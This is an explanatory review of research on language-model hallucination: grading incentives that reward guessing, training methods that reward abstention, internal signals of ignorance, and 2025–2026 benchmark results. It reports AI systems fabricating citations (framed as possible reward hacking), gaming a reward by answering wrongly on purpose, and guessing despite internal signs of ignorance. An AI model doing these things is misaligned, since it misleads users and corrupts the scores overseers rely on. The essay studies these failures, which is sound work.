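Suppose a test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for anything else. A model that has no information about a stranger's birthday scores 1/365 of a point on average if it guesses, and zero if it abstains. The guess is almost certainly wrong, but a wrong answer loses no points, so the model should always guess. Kalai and colleagues prove that this holds for any question graded this way, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers, because at least one answer must have some chance of being right.

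"Why Language Models Hallucinate" reviews ten influential tests and finds that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. WildBench's graders score replies to real users' requests out of 10. A reply that doesn't help with the problem gets 3 or 4, and a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations gets 5 or 6, so a model may still score higher by making something up than by admitting uncertainty. SWE-bench, a widely used programming test, gives a wrong fix and an admission of uncertainty the same score.

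Developers choose between models and training methods partly by these scores, so the scores can encourage guessing even if nobody trains a model on the tests. A technique that reduces false answers will often reduce accuracy too, making it look worse on a leaderboard.

Kalai and colleagues compared o4-mini and GPT-5-mini on SimpleQA. As in OpenAI's earlier figures, GPT-5-mini was less accurate (16.0% against 20.6%) but gave far fewer false answers (20.8% against 76.8%). They then told both models in the prompt how the test would score them, with no penalty for errors and no credit for abstaining. GPT-5-mini was then slightly more accurate (21.8% against 20.2%), so its lower accuracy before apparently came from abstaining, not from knowing less. But the change in the prompt also raised its rate of false answers from 20.8% to 76.7%.

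### When a guess is worth the risk

Some exams discourage guessing by taking off marks for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0 and a wrong answer scores −L. If a model's best answer has a probability p of being right, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p)L

This is above zero when p(1 + L) > L, so the model should answer only if

p > L / (1 + L)

With L = 3, the threshold is 3/4. At 80% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points, so the model should answer. At 70%, it is 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2, so the model should abstain.

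The threshold is 50% for a penalty of 1 and 90% for a penalty of 9. With no penalty, as in plain accuracy scoring, it is zero. Even a tiny penalty is enough for the stranger's birthday, since any penalty above 1/364 makes abstaining better than picking one of 365 dates. The size of the penalty matters more when the model has partial knowledge.

A test can set the same threshold without negative marks by giving L/(1 + L) credit for abstaining. At L = 3, "I don't know" scores 0.75 and an error scores 0, so answering raises the expected score only when the model's chance of being right is above 75%.

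No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Kalai and colleagues point out that a made-up expansion of an acronym does less harm than a made-up weight limit for a lift. A question alone doesn't show which penalty the examiner will apply, so they propose open rubrics, which state the scoring in the question itself. When unsure, a reliable model would then guess if errors carry no penalty and abstain if the penalty is high.

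### The open-rubric experiment

Kalai and colleagues ran four models on all 4,326 SimpleQA questions in February 2026 to find out which kind of test would encourage developers to reduce hallucination. They ran each model with and without a simple consistency check, in which the model answers twice and then judges whether its two answers agree. The system gives the first answer if they agree and abstains otherwise.

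Each table cell gives the average score without the check, then with it. The penalised score uses L = 1, so it is the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones.

| Model | Accuracy, rubric not stated | Penalised score, rubric not stated | Accuracy, rubric stated | Penalised score, rubric stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
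| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

When the questions did not state the rubric, the check lowered every model's accuracy and raised every penalised score. The difference between the two scores shows that Gemini's wrong answers fell from 28% to 9%, while its right answers fell from 71% to 61%. The check removed 19 wrong answers for every 10 right ones, so it is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is more than about half the credit for a right one. A leaderboard based on accuracy would still show it as a ten-point loss.

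When the questions included the rubric, the check helped on both measures. The gain in accuracy came from a different check. With no penalty for errors, the prompt included an instruction never to abstain, so the check picked the better of the two answers and withheld nothing. Abstaining still loses right answers. The open rubric lets a model avoid that loss only on a test where abstaining is pointless, so a developer who reports open-rubric scores has no reason to leave the check out.

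The models did not follow the stated rubric very well. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four scored below zero without the check, so a program that always abstained would have beaten them. A score below zero at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three-quarters of the answers a model gave were right. Telling a model the penalty is therefore not enough to make it reliable. Training on open-rubric questions might help, but Kalai and colleagues did not train any models. They also acknowledge that users rarely say how confident they want an answer to be.

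### Rewarding abstention in training

Developers can put the penalty into training as well as into tests. In reinforcement learning, a model writes several answers to a question, a grader scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Usually the grader checks only whether an answer is right. Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *TruthRL*, gave abstention a score of its own:

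- +1 for a right answer
- 0 for an abstention
- −1 for a wrong answer

This is the penalised score with L = 1. The training algorithm compares the reward r for each answer with the rewards for the other answers in its group:

advantage = (r − group mean) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. Suppose a group consists of one abstention and one wrong answer. If everything except a right answer scores −1, the two replies have the same reward and training cannot favour either. With the three-way reward, they score 0 and −1, the mean is −0.5, and the advantages are +1 and −1, so the model learns to abstain. If right answers outnumber wrong ones in a group, the mean is above zero and abstaining has a negative advantage, so the model learns to answer. Abstaining has zero advantage when right and wrong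 answers are equally common, which is the 50% threshold that L = 1 implies.

Wei and colleagues tested the method on four sets of factual questions. These are the average results for the eight-billion-weight version of Llama 3.1 without documents to consult. R-Tuning, an older method, finds questions that the model never gets right in 256 attempts and fine-tunes the model to answer them with "I don't know".

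| Training | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Share of given answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| Reward for accuracy only | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 37% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| TruthRL | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |

The reward for accuracy eliminated abstention. R-Tuning made the model abstain on nearly half of the questions, but the answers it still gave were no more reliable than before, as if it had chosen at random which questions to skip. After TruthRL, the model abstained about as often, but almost entirely on questions it would have got wrong.

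After TruthRL, the model's share of right answers was 1 point lower than the original model's and 6 points lower than after training for accuracy. When the model could read retrieved documents, it gave 44.4% right answers after TruthRL and 52.2% after accuracy training, but wrong answers fell from 47.7% with accuracy training to 18.8% with TruthRL. Qwen 2.5, a similar-sized model from Alibaba, lost more right answers. Without documents, it answered 28.6% of questions correctly after accuracy training but only 18.6% after TruthRL, when it abstained on more than two-thirds of them.

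The models did not fully learn the rule either. Without documents, Llama answered only 24% of the questions in MuSiQue, each of which requires several facts, and it gave twice as many wrong answers as right ones. Under its own reward, it would have scored higher by abstaining on every question.

### Training a model to state its confidence

TruthRL builds a single threshold into the model, but a chatbot that gives medical advice needs a higher one than a chatbot that helps with a pub quiz. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a model to attach a confidence q, between 0 and 1, to each answer. If c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

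R = c − (q − c)²

The squared term is the Brier score, a standard way to grade forecasts. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − p(1 − q)² − (1 − p)q²

The slope of the expected reward with respect to q is 2(p − q), so the reward is highest when q = p, where it equals p². The model therefore does best by reporting its true chance of being right. Because p² rises with p, it also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right.

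A scoring rule can easily fail this second test. If a logarithmic score replaces the Brier score, for example, a model can score higher by answering wrongly on purpose. An answer with an even chance of being right earns 0.5 − ln 2 on average, or about −0.19, if the model reports its confidence honestly, while a deliberately wrong answer with a confidence of zero earns 0.

Damani and colleagues trained a seven-billion-weight version of Qwen 2.5 on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a set of multi-step questions that come with passages. They had removed some of the necessary passages from two-thirds of the questions. They then tested the model on similar questions and on six other sets, which ranged from trivia to mathematics and graduate-level science. Calibration error is the average gap between the model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

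| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | Calibration error, HotpotQA | Accuracy, six other sets | Calibration error, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of these | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for accuracy only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Accuracy and Brier score | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the extra term lowered accuracy by less than a point and made the model's confidence very accurate. On the other datasets, the accuracy reward alone made calibration worse than before training, while the combined reward halved the original calibration error.

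This method doesn't reduce the number of false answers, because the model still answers every question. To reduce them, a developer has to withhold any answer whose confidence is below L/(1 + L), choosing L to suit the use. Displaying the confidence instead is less safe because, as Kalai and colleagues point out, some users will ignore a low rating.

### What training for reasoning does to abstention

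Developers also use reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length before they answer. Damani and colleagues note that almost all of this training rewards only correctness. By the argument above, such training should discourage models from saying they do not know.

Two studies from 2025 suggest that some fine-tuning makes models less likely to say they do not know. *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (2025) reports that reinforcement fine-tuning erodes a model's tendency to refuse unanswerable questions, and that adding artificial mathematics problems with no answer to the training data reduces this effect. In *AbstentionBench*, Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets, which included questions with unknown answers, false premises and missing details. Fine-tuning for reasoning made abstention worse by 24% on average, even in mathematics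 and science, the subjects in which reasoning models get the most explicit training. Making models larger hardly helped.

These results suggest that the problem lies more in the usual reward than in reinforcement learning. Wei and colleagues trained Llama using the same algorithm with two different rewards, and it abstained on none of the questions after training with one reward and on almost half after training with the other. Reasoning models also differ in how often they guess. Judging from the scores in the open-rubric experiment, Gemini 3 Pro abstained on about 1% of the questions and Claude Opus 4.5 on about a third when the prompt did not mention scoring.

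### Whether models guess despite internal signs of ignorance

Training a model to abstain is much easier if its internal states already distinguish questions it can answer from questions it can't. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models have an internal signal for whether a problem is solvable, but often fail to abstain when it isn't.

*The Commit-Abstain Circuit* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traced this failure to particular parts of the network. Before a model writes the first token of its reply, it scores every possible token. The researchers took the highest score among tokens that begin an answer and subtracted the highest score among tokens that begin an abstention, such as "I don't know". If this margin is positive, the model is about to answer.

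They measured the margin in ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights, on a mixture of answerable and unanswerable questions. Its sign matched what the model then did in 97.6% of cases. In a random pair of one answerable and one unanswerable question, the unanswerable one had the lower margin about 81% of the time. But the margin was positive for 27% of the unanswerable questions, so the models were about to answer them.

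The margin is a sum of contributions from the network's components, and a small share of them, typically about 5%, has most of the influence on the decision. Components that favour answering tend to come in earlier layers than those that favour abstaining, and the later ones are often too weak to reverse the earlier ones. Moderately amplifying the later components cut answers to unanswerable questions from 29.6% to 19.7%, but raised abstentions on answerable questions from 32.0% to 41.5%. The models abstained more often but did not get better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

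Nguyen and colleagues go a little too far in calling hallucination a failure of control rather than of knowledge. The margin separates the two kinds of question on average, but this doesn't show that a sign of ignorance was present every time a model answered wrongly.

The separate contributions did contain more information than their sum. A small network given them made the right decision 81.4% of the time, compared with 69.2% for the models' own margins. The improvement came mostly from needless abstentions, which fell from 32.0% to 12.7%. If the test had equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions, as the other figures imply, the share of unanswerable questions that were answered fell only from about 30% to about 25%.

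The study also leaves out wrong answers to answerable questions. It is therefore unclear how far its findings apply to arbitrary facts, such as a stranger's birthday, which has an answer even if the model has never seen it.

Fake citations are closer to that case. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, Naboulsi (2026) put 900 questions about US case law, scientific research and medicine to 12 versions of openly available models, taken from different stages of training. Some questions were about well-known works, some about obscure ones, and some had no real work to cite. An automated judge with web search checked the citations.

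Asking for at least two citations raised the estimated share of replies with a fabricated citation from 34% to 74% in post-trained models. Asking for a long answer without mentioning sources raised it to 45%, so length explains only part of the rise. In models that had only been pretrained, asking for citations lowered the share from 9% to 1%. But those models seldom cited anything, and another pretrained model that Naboulsi added later fabricated citations more often when asked for them.

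You would expect this if post-training rewards answers that look well sourced. To test whether a careless grader would reward such answers, Naboulsi trained a simple scorer on surface features of citations, with no information about whether the cited works existed. The scorer rated the post-trained model's reply higher in 86% of pairs, almost entirely because that reply had more citations.

Still, he concludes only that the incentive explanation is possible. A model that has learned to follow instructions will supply two citations when asked for two, whatever its training rewarded. Most of the increase also appeared after supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates example replies, and before the stages that use preferences or rewards. The rates are approximate, because the judge's weighted accuracy was 72% on a sample that Naboulsi checked by hand, and nobody else labelled the sample.

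Naboulsi also looked for internal signs of fabrication in Tülu 3, a model with eight billion weights, using a probe, a simple classifier that reads a network's internal activity. A probe trained on real and fake citations scored 0.89 at separating them on new questions (0.5 is chance), and the difficulty of the questions did not explain this. Naboulsi explicitly declines to conclude that the model knows a citation is fake, because the probe shows only that the activity differs. A reliable difference would be enough to train a model to abstain.

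### The objection that incentives cannot reach the cause

Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025) argue in *Incentives or Ontology?* that training and scoring models to say they do not know treats only a symptom. They say a transformer learns which words go together but has no access to the things the words refer to. Where its training data is thin, it fills the gap with whatever keeps the text coherent. It must always produce a next token, so it never really chooses between answering and holding back. A low probability indicates that a pattern is rare, not that the model lacks a fact. In their view, rewards can change how often the model guesses but can't give it a basis for deciding when to guess.

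The proposed alternative is a "Licensing Oracle", a separate program that checks each proposed answer against a structured database and blocks any answer it can't confirm. In tests on US rivers and on philosophers, no false answers got through.

The part of the argument about next tokens is weak, because a model can abstain by producing the tokens "I don't know". Ackermann and Emanuilov accept that a model can learn to produce those words, but object that nothing inside it indicates when they are appropriate. The evidence from TruthRL contradicts this. The training made the answers Llama still gave much more reliable, which could not have happened if the model were abstaining at random. A statistical signal that tracks whether an answer is likely to be right can guide abstention, whether or not it counts as knowledge.

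The oracle shows that an external check is sufficient when the database covers the question, but not that only an external check can work. If the database is correct, a program that passes only the answers the database confirms will almost certainly let no false ones through.

The narrower point that incentives can't supply a missing fact still holds, and they have not produced a model that never guesses wrongly. After TruthRL training, Llama still gave false answers to a fifth of the questions. Kalai and colleagues would probably agree with much of this, since they use the singleton bound to trace the origin of hallucination to pretraining, and blame incentives for its persistence. Ackermann and Emanuilov have good reason to want an external check if the goal is no false answers at all, but the experiments show that changing the reward helps make them much rarer.

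### Whether abstention carries over to unfamiliar subjects

Bowen Xu objects that an error detector must itself generalise. This objection is harder to answer, because any detector will be used on cases unlike those in its training and will misjudge some of them. Xu is writing about a separate detector, but the objection also applies when the model itself decides whether to abstain.

He is right that abstention has to generalise, but it may do so more easily than answers do. To answer a question about a stranger's birthday, a model needs the date, and learning one stranger's date does not help with the next. It only needs to detect that the name is unfamiliar to abstain, and the same cue could work for every stranger. When the cue is unclear, developers can also choose to make the system err towards abstaining, though it will then withhold some right answers.

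This has had mixed results so far. Damani and colleagues' model had a calibration error of 0.03 on the kind of question it had trained on and 0.21 on the six other sets. The 0.21 is much better than the 0.46 from rewarding accuracy alone, but a stated confidence that is off by 21 percentage points on average is a poor basis for a 75% threshold.

Nguyen and colleagues tested their small network on two sets of questions it had not been trained on. It improved on the models' own decisions in all 24 combinations of model and question set. The average gain was 6.9 percentage points, compared with 12.2 on the sets used for training. On one of the new sets, SelfAware, average accuracy rose from 67% to 76%. The other, HotpotQA, is a less demanding test because its multi-step questions resemble some of those in the training data.

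Besides the probe for citations, Naboulsi trained one on true and false general statements. It scored 0.95 on those statements but only 0.43 on citations, which was no better than chance. Both tasks involve telling truth from falsehood, and the model's activity did contain a usable signal about citations, but the probe trained on general statements did not detect it.

These tests all use questions that researchers had already collected, so they provide little evidence about the open-ended changes that concern Bowen Xu. In more ordinary uses, a company that wants a chatbot to abstain below 75% confidence can't assume that a threshold set on trivia will work for questions about its own products. It would have to check the threshold on those questions, and check it again when the products change.

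## How much hallucination remains in current models

Measured hallucination rates depend on the questions in a test and what counts as an error, so there is no single figure. On LongFact, which tests long answers about well-documented topics, OpenAI's GPT-5 models had a hallucination rate of about 1% without searching the web. On HalluHard, a February 2026 test of cited answers on specialist subjects, GPT-5 had a rate of 72%.

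### What HalluHard counts

*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) uses 950 opening questions, with 250 each on legal cases, research papers and medical guidelines, and 200 on programming. After each of the tested model's first two answers, a second language model reads the conversation and asks a follow-up question. The tested model is prompted to cite a source for every factual claim.

In the first three fields, an automated judge picks out up to five claims from each answer, looks for the cited source and reads its full text where it can. A claim counts as hallucinated if the source doesn't exist or doesn't support it. The hallucination rate is the share of checkable claims that are hallucinated. In programming, it is the share of answers that install, import or call something that doesn't exist.

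The table gives the rates, in percent, for some of the models. To save money, Fan and colleagues used only 100 opening questions in each of the first three fields, so each figure for those fields comes from at most 1,500 claims.

| Model | Average | Legal cases | Research | Medicine | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 85.1 | 77.3 | 96.9 | 95.3 | 71.0 |
| GPT-5 | 71.8 | 52.8 | 91.1 | 92.8 | 50.3 |
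| GPT-5, reasoning | 64.8 | 46.9 | 87.3 | 83.8 | 41.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 58.8 | 46.4 | 79.4 | 72.7 | 36.8 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 53.8 | 33.5 | 75.3 | 74.0 | 32.2 |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and search | 38.2 | 35.6 | 52.6 | 48.8 | 15.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.9 | 46.0 | 84.1 | 85.9 | 31.7 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 79.5 | 67.1 | 92.9 | 95.7 | 62.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.0 | 44.8 | 84.0 | 85.6 | 25.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 30.2 | 33.0 | 29.6 | 29.2 | 29.0 |

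The 60% for Opus 4.5 does not mean that 60% of what it said was false. A true claim with the wrong citation fails, so the test is closer to the summarisation sense of hallucination than to a count of falsehoods. The questions are also deliberately hard. Half of the research questions, for example, come from papers with between 5 and 30 citations. The judge makes mistakes too. On about 120 claims that two people had also checked, it agreed with them 88% of the time about whether the source supported the claim. (The two people agreed with each other 92.5% of the time.)

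Single-question tests may understate how much models hallucinate. In the fields with citations, hallucination rates rose as the conversation went on, and between 3% and 20% of the false references in a model's first answer reappeared later. In programming, rates fell, probably because the follow-up questions there were narrower.

### Size and reasoning

Larger models hallucinated less, but the gain varied by field. Between GPT-5-nano and GPT-5, the hallucination rate fell by more than 20 points in law and programming, by 6 in research and by less than 3 in medicine. GPT-5.2 then improved on GPT-5 by 13 points on average. This is a large change within one model family, but we can't tell from the scores how much of it came from size, better data or different post-training.

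The effect of reasoning is easier to isolate, because the same model can run with reasoning on or off. Switching it on lowered the average by 7 points for GPT-5 and 5 for GPT-5.2. DeepSeek's reasoning mode did 1 point worse than its ordinary mode.

Reasoning for longer helped less reliably. On legal questions, GPT-5.2's hallucination rate was 46.4% with no reasoning, 28.8% at low effort, 33.5% at medium and 25.7% at high. Opus 4.5's rate stayed between 44.7% and 46.2% at all three effort settings, but its answers grew longer, so the judge's sample contained 1,184 claims at low effort and 1,454 at high. At those rates, the number of hallucinated claims rose from about 547 to about 651.

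Reasoning has a similarly small effect in somewhat newer models on *HalluWorld* (2026), a controlled benchmark that compares models' statements with a reference world. On its 12 hardest settings, reasoning lowered the average hallucination rate from 19.5% to 17.8% for Claude Opus 4.6 and from 20.0% to 17.9% for Sonnet 4.6. OpenAI's older o3 had the lowest rate, 15.5%.

### Why search leaves errors

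Search made the biggest difference in HalluHard. It halved Opus 4.5's average hallucination rate and cut GPT-5.2's from 53.8% to 38.2%. GPT-5.2's rate on legal cases and Opus 4.5's on programming rose slightly with search, but chance could explain increases that small.

For the research questions, Fan and colleagues reported the two kinds of failure separately. A claim can fail in both ways.

| Model | Source false | Claim unsupported by source |
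|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 38.6% | 83.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5, search | 7.0% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning | 28.1% | 73.8% |
| GPT-5.2, reasoning and search | 6.4% | 51.6% |

For Opus 4.5, unsupported claims fell by 54 percentage points and false sources by 32. Unsupported claims fell less as a proportion (65% against 82%), and far more of them remained. With search, the model's overall failure rate on these questions was 29.6%, and only 7.0% of claims had a false source. So in at least three-quarters of the remaining failures, the source was real but didn't contain the claim. For GPT-5.2, that share was nearly nine-tenths.

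A search result usually contains a title and a link, which is enough to get a reference right, but checking a claim requires reading the document. The models in the test couldn't open PDF files from the links they found, and many research papers are available mainly as PDFs. A model can then cite the right paper but guess its contents. In one of Fan and colleagues' examples, a model correctly cited the paper that introduced SimpleQA, but said that the test covers time-sensitive knowledge. According to the paper, the answers should not change over time.

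Fan and colleagues suspect that the training data makes this worse. Paper titles and the names of software functions appear all over the web, while the details often appear only in the full text. A model is therefore most likely to need the document for claims that a search result doesn't settle. They also found that Claude cited encyclopedias more often and GPT cited research papers more often, which probably explains some of the gap between the two. Opus 4.5 may have done better partly by choosing sources that were easier to read.

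A model can give a wrong answer even when it has a source to read. In a test for the *New York Times*, the start-up Oumi put 4,326 SimpleQA questions to Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries that appear above search results. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, one summary drew on a website that listed Yo-Yo Ma as a member of the Classical Music Hall of Fame, but said there was no record of his induction. Another drew on conflicting pages and gave the wrong opening year for the Bob Marley Museum.

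One study found that Google's search summaries were right 85% of the time with Gemini 2 and 91% with Gemini 3, but the share of *correct* answers that the linked pages didn't fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Google disputes the study, which relied on an AI checker and on questions that Google says are unlike real searches.

Still, the accuracy figures suggest that search removes many errors. Without search, Gemini 3 Pro answered 28% of the same questions incorrectly in Kalai and colleagues' rubric experiment. Sims reports in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day* that Google's internal tests also found a 28% error rate for Gemini 3 without search. With search, at most 9% of answers were wrong. The comparison is rough because AI Overviews probably ran a less capable version of Gemini 3, according to The Decoder.

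OpenAI's GPT-5 with reasoning and search reached 95.1% on SimpleQA. About 3% of the test's answers are thought to be wrong, so there is little room to improve. Search nearly solves the problem for short facts that a web page states plainly, but it helps much less with claims that require careful reading.

### A low rate with many unanswered questions

AA-Omniscience, a benchmark run by the AI model comparison company Artificial Analysis, measures what models do without search. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original version, which had 6,000 questions taken from academic and industry sources. The current version has 3,000. Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, so scores on the two versions aren't directly comparable.

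A grading model marks each response as right, wrong, partly right or not attempted. The test defines its hallucination rate as

wrong / (wrong + partly right + not attempted)

This formula excludes right answers, so it measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it fails to give a right one, not how often it gives wrong answers overall. The test also has a net score, the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones.

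As of early November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 4%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon at 11%. Carbon has the highest net score, at 54. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 answers the most questions correctly, at 68%, and has a net score of 46.

You can work out the rest from these figures. If C is Carbon's percentage of right answers, then it has 0.11 × (100 − C) wrong ones, and

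C − 0.11 × (100 − C) = 54

so C is about 58.6. The same reasoning gives Fable 5.1's wrong answers as 68 − 46 = 22%.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partly right or not attempted | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58.6% | 4.6% | 36.9% | 11% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% |

Carbon gives about a fifth as many wrong answers as Fable 5.1, but leaves more than a third of the questions without a full answer. On these figures, Fable 5.1 is the better choice if a wrong answer does less than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and Carbon is the better choice otherwise.

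Argon is even more cautious. Its net score is outside the top three, so it is at most about 46. With a hallucination rate of 4%, Argon must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly, and nearly all of its other responses must have been partial answers or abstentions.

The same arithmetic helps with some confusing press reports. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, attributes the 4.2% to Carbon, but Artificial Analysis's own figures suggest that it is Argon's rate. Voss also writes that Grok 4.2 hallucinated on about 22% of questions, but the 22% in Artificial Analysis's table is a percentage of only the responses that weren't correct. Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) cites Carbon's net score of 54 as evidence that the best models are far from reliable, but most of the shortfall from 100 comes from questions that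 Carbon didn't fully answer, which reflects limits in its knowledge more than in its honesty.

The rate can also rise when a model improves. Suppose a model gets 50 questions right and 10 wrong, and declines 40. Its hallucination rate is 10 out of the 50 it didn't get right, or 20%. It then learns the answers to 30 of the questions it had declined. It now gets 80 right and 10 wrong, and declines 10, so its rate is 10 out of 20, or 50%, even though it makes no more false statements. Conversely, the model with the lowest rate on an earlier version of the Artificial Analysis table, at 1%, was MiniCPM5-1B, a tiny model that presumably knew rather little.

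### What has changed since 2025

When the original test launched in November 2025, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones, and the best net scores were slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, *AA-Omniscience*, 2025). A year later, the best net score is 54. The questions have changed since then, which makes the comparison inexact, but the change lowered most models' scores, so it can't easily explain the rise.

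Some of the improvement comes from extra knowledge and some from abstention. Gemini 3.1 Pro is the clearest case of abstention. The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index* reports that its hallucination rate was 38 points lower than Gemini 3 Pro's. In April 2026, Artificial Analysis still listed Gemini 3 Pro among the three most accurate entries, with 56%, but not Gemini 3.1 Pro. The newer model apparently had no more knowledge but guessed less often when it lacked the answer.

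Larger models do not reliably hallucinate less. In the 2025 results, larger models tended to give more right answers, but Claude Haiku 4.5, the smallest of Anthropic's models at the time, had the lowest hallucination rate. The rates for GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were more than three times as high.

Models also still guess in the cases where abstaining is hardest. In a separate experiment, Fan and colleagues asked models 350 short questions about artworks and papers, some invented and others real but obscure. The models abstained more often on the invented ones. The researchers suspect that a real item leaves some trace in the training data, enough to prompt an answer but not enough to get it right. A test that uses only invented names could therefore make a model look more careful than it is. Reasoning made GPT-5.2 abstain more on these questions but made DeepSeek abstain less.

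None of these gains can be traced to a new theory of generalisation. Larger models and longer reasoning were already the usual ways to improve accuracy, and search supplies information the model lacks. Abstention is more closely connected to theory, but the relevant theory is about incentives. In its launch announcement, Artificial Analysis argued, like Kalai and colleagues, that scoring without penalising errors encourages guessing. Its overall ranking of models now gives 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding hallucination, so a model can rank lower for guessing freely. The published scores don't show whether this is why Google's models became more cautious.
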